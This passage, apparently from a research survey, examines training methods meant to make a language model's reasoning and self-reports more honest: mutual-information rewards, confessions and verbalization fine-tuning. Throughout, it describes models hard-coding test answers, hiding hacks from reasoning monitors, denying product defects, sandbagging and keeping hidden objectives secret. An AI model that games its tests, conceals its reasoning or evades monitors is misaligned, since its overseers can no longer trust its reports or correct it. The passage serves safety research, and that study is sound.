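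This reward needs no labels, reference answers or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The main extra computation is scoring, which takes 64 probability calculations for a group of 8 responses and 1,024 for a group of 32. This makes the method hard to extend to agents that act over many steps.

Average informativeness can rise because informative chains become more informative while a few stay empty. A monitor is most likely to miss a hack that follows an empty chain. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. If the 75th percentile is 0.4, chains that score 0.5 and 0.9 both count as 0.4, so only improvements among the less informative chains affect training.

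### Keeping the meaning of the reasoning fixed

Mutual information does not depend on what the words mean. Suppose a model writes innocent-looking reasoning before every hack and describes a hack before every honest program. Its reasoning would perfectly predict whether it hacks, but a monitor that took the reasoning at face value would be wrong every time.

To discourage such private codes, the researchers limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence from the starting model,

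$$D_{\chi^2} = \sum_o \frac{\big(\pi(o\mid x,z)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x,z)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x,z)},$$

and keep its average below a budget $\epsilon$, usually between 0.4 and 1. Suppose that reasoning about a general formula originally led to honest code 90% of the time and to a hack 10% of the time. If training changed the split to 80:20, the divergence would be 0.11. If it changed the split to 50:50, the divergence would be 1.78, well over the budget.

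The objective's information reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning, while the divergence limit applies only to how it writes its output. An automatic controller increases the limit's weight when the divergence exceeds the budget and reduces it when the divergence falls below the budget.

The limit preserves whatever meanings the starting model gave its reasoning, including bad ones. If that model already used a harmless phrase as a signal for a hack, the limit would help preserve that signal. The limit also does not hold the model's overall behaviour fixed, because the model can still change how often it writes each kind of reasoning chain.

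### Repairing reasoning after compression

Anwar and colleagues first damaged the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by penalising long responses. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the median length of its reasoning fell from 881 to 261 tokens over 200 training steps. Another language model rated how completely and legibly the reasoning explained each answer, and the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

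With a budget of 1, training on the new objective recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. Taking only the worst of four chains for each question, it recovered 60.8% of the loss. It was less effective outside the science questions it was trained on:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
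| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The repair did not reduce accuracy. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 78% to 59% during compression, then rose to 64% after the repair. Two other language-model judges, from Anthropic and Google, also rated the repaired reasoning higher.

This experiment is weak evidence for rewarding mutual information in particular, because a much simpler control, which rewarded correct answers and every extra token of reasoning, was competitive. If a developer has shortened the reasoning too much, letting the model write more may be enough.

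### Repairing reasoning after pressure from a monitor

Length does not explain the results for a different kind of damage, caused by rewarding a model for evading a monitor of its reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write short Python programs that passed the tests it could see, while also rewarding it for evading the monitor. By the end of training, 86% of its programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor flagged 1.4% of these hacks.

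They then tried several ways to repair this model. In the table, "correct" means that a program passed all the tests, and g-mean² is calculated from the average rates.

| Training | Hacks | Correct | Hacks flagged | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (damaged model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
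| Without the cap | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 0.41 |
| Without the cap's companion, the divergence limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

The length control's chains of thought were about as long on average as the full method's (233 tokens against 237), but the monitor flagged only 3.9% of its hacks, so the extra length contributed little to detection.

The full method has the lowest g-mean² of the three versions that use mutual information. The researchers prefer it because it produces more than twice as many correct programs as the version without the divergence limit, and about a fifth as many false alarms. This is sensible for a coding assistant, but a designer who went by g-mean² alone would have chosen another version. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the hacks, and the share it flagged varied considerably between the five training runs, with a standard error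 of 7 points.

The improvement didn't come merely from the repaired model switching to hacks that are easier to spot. Almost all the damaged model's hacks checked whether the input matched a visible test and, if so, returned the expected answer. Among hacks of this same type, the share flagged rose from 1.4% to 42.4%.

In one task, the model had to convert degrees to radians, and the visible tests used 90 and 60 degrees. The damaged model's reasoning gave the correct formula, but its program returned stored answers for those two inputs. After training, one version of the model still hacked the task, but its reasoning described checking for 90 and 60 and ignoring all other inputs, and the monitor flagged it. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the reasoning still described a general solution while the program recognised the test inputs, and the monitor missed the hack.

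### Revelation and replacement

Reasoning can become a better guide to behaviour in two ways. In the first, called revelation, the model keeps hacking but describes the hack in its reasoning. In the second, called replacement, it stops hacking and writes ordinary reasoning followed by ordinary code. The objective does not favour either one, and which is easier depends on the kinds of response the starting model can already produce.

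Anwar and colleagues tested which had happened by having the damaged model write programs from the repaired model's chains of thought. It solved 47.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 12.0% with its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% from the same chains. The damaged model could therefore already turn good reasoning into good code, and training had mainly taught it to write such reasoning, which is replacement. The higher detection rate on the remaining hacks, however, is a sign of revelation.

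In another experiment, training on the new objective made a model deceive customers less often and made its deception easier to detect. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed this. The model then denied the defect in 56% of conversations about a faulty product, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After training on the new objective, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, although the model's reasoning did not get longer.

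Replacing the model's existing behaviour is welcome when the new behaviour is better, but the objective does not guarantee this. Without the divergence limit, the customer-service model stopped denying defects altogether. On the science questions, removing the limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 27% and nearly quadrupled the length of the reasoning. A developer who only wants to observe a model's existing behaviour more clearly should expect this method to change it too.

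### Checks for copying, and results on undamaged models

The simplest way for a model to make its reasoning predict its output is to copy the output into the reasoning. The repaired coding model did this in 35% of its chains of thought. When the researchers deleted the copied passages, the share of hacks the monitor flagged fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Among chains that had never contained a copy, it flagged 27.3% of hacks. Copying may therefore explain some of the gain, but most of the gain remains without it.

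The reward gives the model less reason to copy the answer than one might expect. On a sample of science questions, a trained model's ordinary reasoning scored 97% as high as the bare answer, and reasoning with the answer added at the end scored highest. Copying could still become a problem for a model trained much longer.

Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on models whose reasoning they had not damaged. They asked a monitor to predict, from part of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning, whether the model's answer to a harmful request would be unsafe. On three sets of such requests, training raised the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) from 64% to 75%, from 68% to 73%, and from 65% to 70%. The reasoning also became slightly shorter. Much of the improvement on the first set came from removing misleading plans. Among partial reasoning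 chains that led to safe answers, the share containing a plan to comply with the harmful request fell from 69% to 24%.

There is weaker evidence that the reasoning came to affect the answer more. On questions about personal disputes, the share of reasoning chains with a passage that clearly changed the model's likely answer rose from 15% to 18%, but the intervals were wide and overlapping, and the chains became nearly twice as long.

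All these gains come from information that the reasoning would otherwise lack. The method doesn't directly reward legibility, and it can't help a monitor that misreads a clear statement. The researchers have not yet tested whether the gains persist after further training or when a model actively tries to evade the monitor.

### Teaching a model to explain what influenced it

Fu and colleagues take a more targeted approach, in which training encourages a model to explain the role of a particular addition to its prompt. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts, identical except that one of each pair contains an added piece of text. The additions fall into four groups:

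| Addition | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence or a preference | 636 | A clinical finding left out of the other prompt |
| A suggested answer | 1,284 | "My tentative guess is 50" |
| A request to underperform | 1,606 | Expertise carries a penalty, so answer incorrectly |
| A reason to deceive | 284 | Admitting to breaking the treadmill would be embarrassing |

For each pair, the researchers recorded both the correct or honest answer and the "target", the answer that the addition favours. When the addition is a request to underperform, the target is any valid but wrong answer.

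They used the data to train models in three separate ways, one of which is supervised fine-tuning on examples that the model writes itself. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and receives private guidance to explain how the addition bears on its decision, even if it rejects or ignores the addition. Another model screens these responses and makes small fixes to the reasoning without changing the answer. The student then learns to write the same responses without seeing the guidance, much as in the last step of reward description training.

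In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own responses, and the frozen teacher only scores them. At each word, the teacher computes the probability of every likely next word with and without the private guidance, and the student learns to match a mixture of the two. If the guidance raises the probability of "because" from 0.1 to 0.5, an equal mixture gives the student a target of 0.3. Words where the guidance makes a larger difference get more weight in training, and the final answer gets none.

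The remaining method is reinforcement learning with a monitor in the reward. A separate model judges whether the answer matches the target. In another call, the same model judges, without seeing the answer, whether the reasoning both relies on the addition and commits to the target.

| | Reasoning relies on the addition and commits to the target | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
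| Answer does not match | −2 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues tested three models on 12 tasks from MonitorBench, a collection of monitorability tests, using three monitors that had played no part in training. Their main score multiplies TPR_mc by the true negative rate among runs that contain the addition but miss the target. These are the scores out of 100, averaged over the three monitors:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | On-policy self-distillation |
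|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.5 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.5 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 45.7 | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.0 |

The score rose for all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and a stricter score based on a lower bound rose for 26. But the gains for Qwen3.5-9B were small, and the scores are averages across tasks with very different results. Fine-tuning raised this model's score on deception by more than 35 points under every monitor but lowered its score on one set of factual questions by 21 points under one monitor.

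The table doesn't establish which method is best, because the researchers gave the methods different amounts of training and tuned fine-tuning more carefully than the others. The main scores also aren't adjusted for the length of the reasoning, so the gains might partly come from longer explanations. The tests used the same broad kinds of addition as the training data, and none included an instruction for the model to hide its reasons.

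### What the monitor's reward teaches

The reward table has side effects that the monitorability scores do not measure. Suppose that, when a model follows an addition, its reasoning admits this with probability $d$. Following the addition then earns on average

$$4d - 2(1-d) = 6d - 2.$$

Rejecting the addition and saying so earns 0, so the model earns more by following additions once $d$ is above one third. When the addition is a request to underperform or a reason to deceive, following it means giving a deliberately wrong answer or lying. These additions make up about half of the training pairs, so the reward favours an openly deceptive model over an honest one.

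Suggested answers create a different problem because all the suggestions in the training data are correct. One problem asks how much remains after someone spends two thirds of $150, and the user guesses 50. Suppose the model calculates 50 for itself and remarks that the guess agrees. Its answer matches the target, but the monitor is instructed not to count independent agreement as reliance on the guess, so this accurate explanation receives a reward of −2. If the model falsely claimed to have relied on the guess, it would receive 4, so it could learn to report influences that didn't exist.

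The two self-distillation methods avoid this problem because the teacher's guidance explicitly allows for rejecting an addition or agreeing with it independently. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that better scores do not establish that the reasoning has become more faithful, and that the reinforcement learning reward does not guarantee that the model will stay accurate on ordinary tasks. A designer who wants to keep a monitor in the reward could give equal reward for accurate accounts of following, rejecting and ignoring an addition, but would need some way of knowing which had happened.

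Counterfactual Simulation Training, by Hase and Potts (2026), has the same aim and uses questions about what would have happened under different conditions. If, according to a model's reasoning, a fever decided the diagnosis, a reader should expect a different answer for a patient without one. Fu and colleagues describe the method as training models to predict such counterfactual outcomes, and note that its training and tests use only two-option multiple-choice questions.

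### The dispute over training on reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the classic objection in 2022, and it applies to any detector. He argued that penalising detected bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Both think developers should train only on the final output and reserve everything else for finding out what the model is doing.

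The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the arguments on both sides and tentatively favours more openness to training against monitors. It quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training applies pressure to some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. People accept this for outputs, so Nanda thinks whether other signals are safe to train on is an empirical question. Nanda was writing about using a model's internal activity in training, not its reasoning, and agrees that training on reasoning has turned out to differ from training on outputs.

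Bronson Schoen replies that developers need to keep at least one detector out of training. If they train only on outputs, they can still look for bad behaviour in the reasoning. If they also train on the reasoning, they have to look in the model's internal activity. If they train on that too and the bad behaviour disappears, it may still be there but undetectable with any of their tools.

This is a strong argument against rewarding a monitor's verdict, because a good result from a similar monitor is then weak evidence. Fu and colleagues reduce the problem by testing with different monitors, but they all read the same text and may make similar mistakes.

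Rewarding mutual information gives a model less incentive to hide hacking in its reasoning, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning looks good. A chain that openly plans a hack scores as well as one that plans honest work, provided that each predicts what follows. If the reasoning doesn't mention hacking, that is therefore better evidence that the model isn't hacking than it would be after training that penalised such mentions. The method isn't fully independent of monitors, though, since Anwar and colleagues chose the divergence budget for their coding experiment partly on the basis of a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates during training.

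Using a monitor to choose between training runs is much milder than using it as a reward. Matt MacDermott, whose argument *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, imagines that 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of those that remain are aligned:

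$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1} = 0.5.$$

If the developer instead rewards models for passing and the test is easy to fool, nearly all of them pass and the aligned share stays at about 10%. Choosing among many runs would gradually reduce this advantage, since some would pass by luck.

Whether pressure on reasoning does harm may also depend on what else the model is rewarded for. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, divide rewards for reasoning into those that support the reward for outputs, are unrelated to it, or oppose it. They predict that only opposing rewards make reasoning less informative, and their experiments confirmed that opposing rewards have this effect. A clear example is penalising a model for mentioning hacks in its reasoning while rewarding the hacks themselves. The mutual-information stage doesn't reward outputs, so this conflict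 can't arise there, but a later stage of ordinary training might overwrite what the model learned.

Supporters can also point to evidence that evasion is harder when both the reasoning and the code are monitored. In the 2025 OpenAI study that showed models learning to hide their hacks, the monitor saw the reasoning but not the code edits, so the model only had to clean up its reasoning. In an Anthropic experiment described in the same essay, researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert subtle backdoors into code. The model learned to use its reasoning to help it succeed when only the code or only the reasoning was monitored, but when both were, it could not do so without alerting the reasoning monitor. This is encouraging, but a more capable model might evade both monitors.

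Leaving the reasoning alone is the safer default for a frontier model whose reasoning is already informative, because the gains on undamaged models are moderate and the largest model in these experiments is well behind the frontier. Intervening is easier to justify when a developer knows that training has damaged the reasoning, since leaving it ungraded can't restore the lost information. In that case, mutual information is a better training target than a monitor's verdict, as long as the developer keeps other detectors out of training.

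Schoen worries that companies will assume a useful method is safe until somebody shows that it causes concealment, and thinks they should instead assume it causes concealment until somebody shows that it doesn't. By that standard, the evidence for the mutual-information method is still incomplete. The method has passed several useful tests, including comparisons at equal length and the removal of copied answers, but its developers have not yet trained a model with it and then given that model a strong incentive to hide something.

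## Training a model to report its own shortcuts

A developer can train a model to disclose its shortcuts without changing how it behaves on the task. Models already do this sometimes. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined agents from 44 model versions on tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions. It estimates that final reports mentioned the conflict in about 83% of honest runs but only 51% of runs in which the agent cheated. Even a report that mentions the faulty test may not admit that the agent exploited it.

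Asking a model for a report in a fixed format may add little without training. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the self-report that the model wrote alongside its answer repeated the account given in the answer.

### A report written after the answer

In OpenAI's confessions method, the model produces a second output, called a confession, after its answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the confession's two parts. The first lists the objectives a good answer should have met and analyses whether the answer met each one. The second lists uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls.

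In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their length. In its confession, the model marked the word-count objective as not met and cited the first sentence, which has 11 words, as evidence.

Another language model grades the confession only for honesty. This judge doesn't need a reference answer, so OpenAI can add confession training to any of its reinforcement learning tasks instead of building special honesty tests. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 on confessions 25% of the time.

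### Keeping the two rewards separate

Admitting a hack increases the reward for the confession and leaves the reward for the answer unchanged. Suppose a hacked solution earns 1 on the task, an honest confession earns 1, and a false denial earns 1 only if it fools the judge, which happens half the time. With separate rewards, hacking and confessing earns 2, while hacking and denying earns 1.5 on average. If the developer instead cancelled the task reward after every admission, confessing would earn 1 and denying would average 1.5, so training would favour denial. Training could also favour denial if a developer used confessions to find hacks and then penalised those hacks.

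The confession's reward shouldn't influence how the model answers either. Barak and colleagues expect blatant misbehaviour to be the easiest kind to confess convincingly. If a judge accepted every confession to a blatant hack but only 80% of accurate reports on honest work, adding the confession's reward to the answer's reward would encourage hacking.

A drawback of separation is that the model keeps whatever it gained by cheating. Barak and colleagues present confessions as a way to report misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

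### How often the model confessed

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports a miss rate of 4.4%, averaged over evaluations designed to induce misbehaviour. This is the share of all runs in which the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. The miss rate would be 4.4% for a model that misbehaves in 44% of runs and confesses in 90% of those, and also for one that misbehaves in 5% of runs and confesses in 12% of those.

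*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the evaluations. It also breaks down the results of five evaluations for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3%, so anything calculated from them is approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about 21% of the responses without any. As a monitor of its own answers, it has a g-mean² of about 0.74. A user who relied on its confessions would miss few hallucinations but would waste time on the false ones, which make up more than a fifth of the total.

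Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as the reason an objective failed, and less likely to write that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. More careful checking, greater honesty or both could explain this improvement. When the model had behaved well, training changed its confessions little, because most were already right before it.

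Results seemed to get worse on a sandbagging test, in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

Confessions also work for models that write no chain of thought, so they might remain useful if reasoning becomes harder to read. However, on several of OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Many of these tests concern what influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to report. Because confessions also follow a fixed format, a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem that the questions don't cover.

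### Acknowledging cues before reinforcement learning

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put the disclosure in the reasoning itself. Unlike the methods in the previous section that train reasoning to be more informative, theirs prepares the model before reinforcement learning begins. They call it verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), and it has these steps:

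1. Give the model multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours A.
2. Find the questions on which the model switches to the cued answer without mentioning the cue.
3. Take the model's reasoning from the version without the cue. Have a stronger model edit it to acknowledge the cue's influence and end in the cued answer.
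4. Fine-tune the model on the edited responses, along with ordinary ones.

The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using two kinds of cue. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. Nine tenths of the prompts contained one of seven kinds of cue, and on those prompts they rewarded the model for giving the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. For comparison, they also trained one model with no preparation and another that they had first taught to ignore cues.

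The table gives averages for the five kinds of cue that VFT had not covered. "Acknowledged" is the share of cue-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the cue's influence. "Undetected" is the share of all responses that follow a cue without mentioning its influence.

| Preparation | Acknowledged, before → after RL | Undetected, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Taught to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
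| VFT | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time, so the difference between them is entirely in how often they disclosed doing so. Teaching the model to ignore cues looked best before reinforcement learning but was worst afterwards, because the reward directly opposed what the model had learned. VFT did not conflict with the reward, since a response can acknowledge a cue and still give the cued answer. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model which already discusses cues can more easily learn to hack by reasoning about them openly.

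In a further test, the researchers left three kinds of cue out of reinforcement learning. The models still learned to follow those cues about 70% of the time. The share of undetected hacks was 15% with VFT, 63% without preparation and 66% for the model taught to ignore cues. The effect of VFT therefore extends beyond the cues used in training, but all seven kinds of cue were fairly similar hints in multiple-choice questions.

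The acknowledgements also became less useful as training went on. Early on, the model often named both the cued answer and the answer it would otherwise have given, but later it tended to remark briefly that it had a hint. Its balanced accuracy at distinguishing influenced from uninfluenced answers peaked at 77%, then fell to 57% because it eventually acknowledged a cue almost every time. Turpin and colleagues think a more realistic mixture of hackable and ordinary tasks would avoid this.

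Verbalization fine-tuning (VFT) reduced accuracy on questions without cues from 73% to 70%. After reinforcement learning, the VFT model's accuracy was 63%, compared with 65% for the model that had not been fine-tuned first. A more serious risk is that reasoning about hacks could help a model find complicated ones it would otherwise have missed.

### Learning from small admissions

Self-report fine-tuning uses much simpler examples. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a school-level factual question, and when the user asks whether that answer was true, it replies truthfully. Half of the initial answers are false.

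They tested it on four long tasks, each with a hidden objective that the model was told to keep secret. In one, it had to book only American Airlines flights even though they were far more expensive. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, which gave it an F1 score of 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases, and revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. Fine-tuning barely changed how often the model completed the hidden objectives or evaded a monitor.

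The hidden objectives were written in the prompt, which makes them easier to report than a tendency acquired in training. The fine-tuned model also followed system instructions less often when the user contradicted them (61% of the time instead of 72%). It may therefore have made some of its admissions because it was less likely to obey the instruction to keep the objectives secret.

The false answers in the training data did more damage than the original capability tests had suggested. In *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right. The model trained with the original recipe answered 43% of them wrongly, compared with 48% for one trained with a close variant and 9% for the untrained model.

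Training a model on its own mistakes kept the error rate at 11% but lost most of the benefit. In one test, each model was instructed to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on supplied wrong answers confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as without training. Chaurasia and colleagues checked whether this was because models believe their own mistakes. Multiplying the model's confidence in those mistakes by five had little effect, so the cause remains unknown. They tested only GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed.

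A developer can avoid the damage by using the ordinary model for the task, then giving its transcripts to a fine-tuned copy and questioning that copy. Li and colleagues found that this method detected hidden objectives nearly as well but recovered fewer details.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool while misbehaving, so that nobody has to question them later. The share of runs in which an agent completed a hidden task undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with almost no false reports. The training examples all involved misbehaviour that the instructions had requested, but the agents also reported some misbehaviour that nobody had requested.

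### Why an admission should be easier than a cover story

The confession judge is a language model, and a policy that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the confession judge. Barak and colleagues accept that it can, but argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by hacking, so hacking earns more reward on average. If the confession judge accepts false denials 50% of the time, admitting the hack earns more than denying it as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than that. This should be achievable, because a model that special-cased the tests can point to the line where it did so, and checking one line is easier than searching a whole program for faults. A false denial is also harder to sustain, since it has to be consistent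 with the rest of the transcript.

OpenAI tested this on the word-count task by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. As the model learned tricks such as the false labels, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the limits, but the model's confessions to breaking them became more accurate, approaching 100%. OpenAI did not repeat the run without the confession reward, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from that reward.

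### Shortcuts the model does not recognise

ML Safety Newsletter reports that all the failures to confess that the researchers observed happened because the model was confused rather than hiding something. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but a model can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed, so confessions help least with the mistakes that a user most needs someone else to find.

The model may also notice a shortcut without regarding it as wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote during 681 runs that involved reward hacking. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. But in 42.7% of the 681 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy, so an honest report from such an agent might describe the hack as an achievement.

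A model that recognises its failure may still not report it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied small models that had to combine four numbers to reach a target. After a failed attempt, the models nearly always reached a point where they could begin a report, but how often they admitted the failure varied widely. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent and consistent. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make them more consistent.

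### Graders that cannot tell

Lying earns more reward than admitting a hack when the judge is more likely to accept a false denial than a true admission. This would happen if a hack left so little trace that the judge accepted 95% of false denials but only 90% of true admissions. The broken word limits were visible in the text once the model had pointed them out. Motives are harder to verify. In the sandbagging test, the wrong answers were easy to see, but the reason for them was not.

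How reliably a model confesses may also depend on whether it expects its honesty to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave models from OpenAI's o3 line different beliefs about what their grader rewarded. A version from late in training broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

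### Rewards that interact

When an admission is part of the answer, the task reward can train it away, because GRPO applies a failed response's low score to the admission too. Feng and colleagues found that this pressure worked against admissions in all 517 relevant groups of responses. Shielding admissions from it raised disclosure by 19 percentage points on average, though only in a pilot with three pairs of runs.

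Paying more for honest answers can create the opposite error. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether programs were correct. "Correct" always earned $b$, because tests can't prove it. "Buggy" earned $r$ if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, and nothing otherwise. If a fraction $p$ of the model's attempted counterexamples work, honesty about a buggy program pays when

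$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $b = 1$, $r$ must exceed about 1.43. The full condition has a higher threshold early in training, because the model is also learning to answer "correct" on programs that are correct. None of the runs with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. But at a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training. Rewards for confession could likewise produce false admissions if the judge accepts them too easily.

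A reward can also reinforce honest reports only if the model produces some. In Feng and colleagues' coding experiments, rewarding reports directly could increase or restore them while the model still produced some, but not after they had vanished. They can vanish by chance. Across 20 repetitions of the same training, which rewarded only solving the number puzzle, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Smaller tests with some other model families did not show such a large spread.

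Feng and colleagues reduced the spread in disclosure rates by penalising drift from the starting model, but only on failed responses in the correct format. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the disclosure rate fell from 0.19 to 0.09, but the model lost some accuracy on the puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09 and accuracy rose by about 7 points. The penalty preserves the starting model's reporting behaviour, so a developer must train the model to admit failures before this stage.

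## Preventing and handling reward hacking during training

A model that reports taking a shortcut still keeps the reward it earned, so training continues to reinforce the shortcut. A developer who expects reward hacking, or finds it partway through a run, can change what earns reward or what the final model retains from training. These options differ in how far an evaluator can trust the results.

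| Option | What it changes | Effect on later evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the environment | The hack stops earning reward | Scores measure the task better, and monitors stay as reliable as before |
| Reward each step alone | A step earns nothing from the later results it causes | An overseer has judged each step, but hacks within a single step remain |
| Penalise detected hacks | Hacks that a monitor catches earn less | An absence of flags becomes weak evidence that the model isn't hacking |
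| Isolate what hacks teach | Updates from detected hacks go into removable parameters | The monitor stays informative, but the final model isn't the one that produced the training record |

### Repairing the environment

Some cheating starts with unclear instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding agents whose specification conflicted with a test. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of their runs overall. When the instructions included a sentence stating which requirement had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. In 279 of them, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

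In a smaller test, reported in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the task measured its chess ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and did not disclose this in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model can work out for itself. In five further games, the model never used the engine, and it lost. The losses are better evidence of the model's chess ability than the earlier wins, which measured the engine.

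Both experiments tested finished models, so they show that clearer instructions can stop a model from cheating once it is trained. During training, the reward matters too. Yan and Hewitt's models had perfectly clear instructions and still learned to break them because doing so earned reward.

Repairing the reward can take several attempts. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings were, then used a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor hacked both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established.

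The repaired reward came from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target. This worked better, but the auditor still raised too many false alarms unless it also practiced on targets with nothing to find. When such targets made up half of each batch, its audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. The false alarms came partly from the choice of tasks, because an auditor that sees only targets with something to find is never penalized for a false accusation.

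Repairing the reward doesn't undo what the model has already learned. If all 16 responses to a question use the old hack and the repaired reward gives each of them 0, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, and the model can keep using the hack. Returning to a checkpoint from before the hack spread is usually safer than continuing the run.

### Rewarding each step alone

Somebody also has to notice a fault before it can be repaired. Google DeepMind designed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) to prevent some hacks that no overseer can recognise (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant for hacks in which an early step sets up a later one.

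Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus everything that follows:

$$\max_a\ \Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots\big]\Big).$$

MONA drops the future rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement of where the action leads:

$$\max_a\ \big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big).$$

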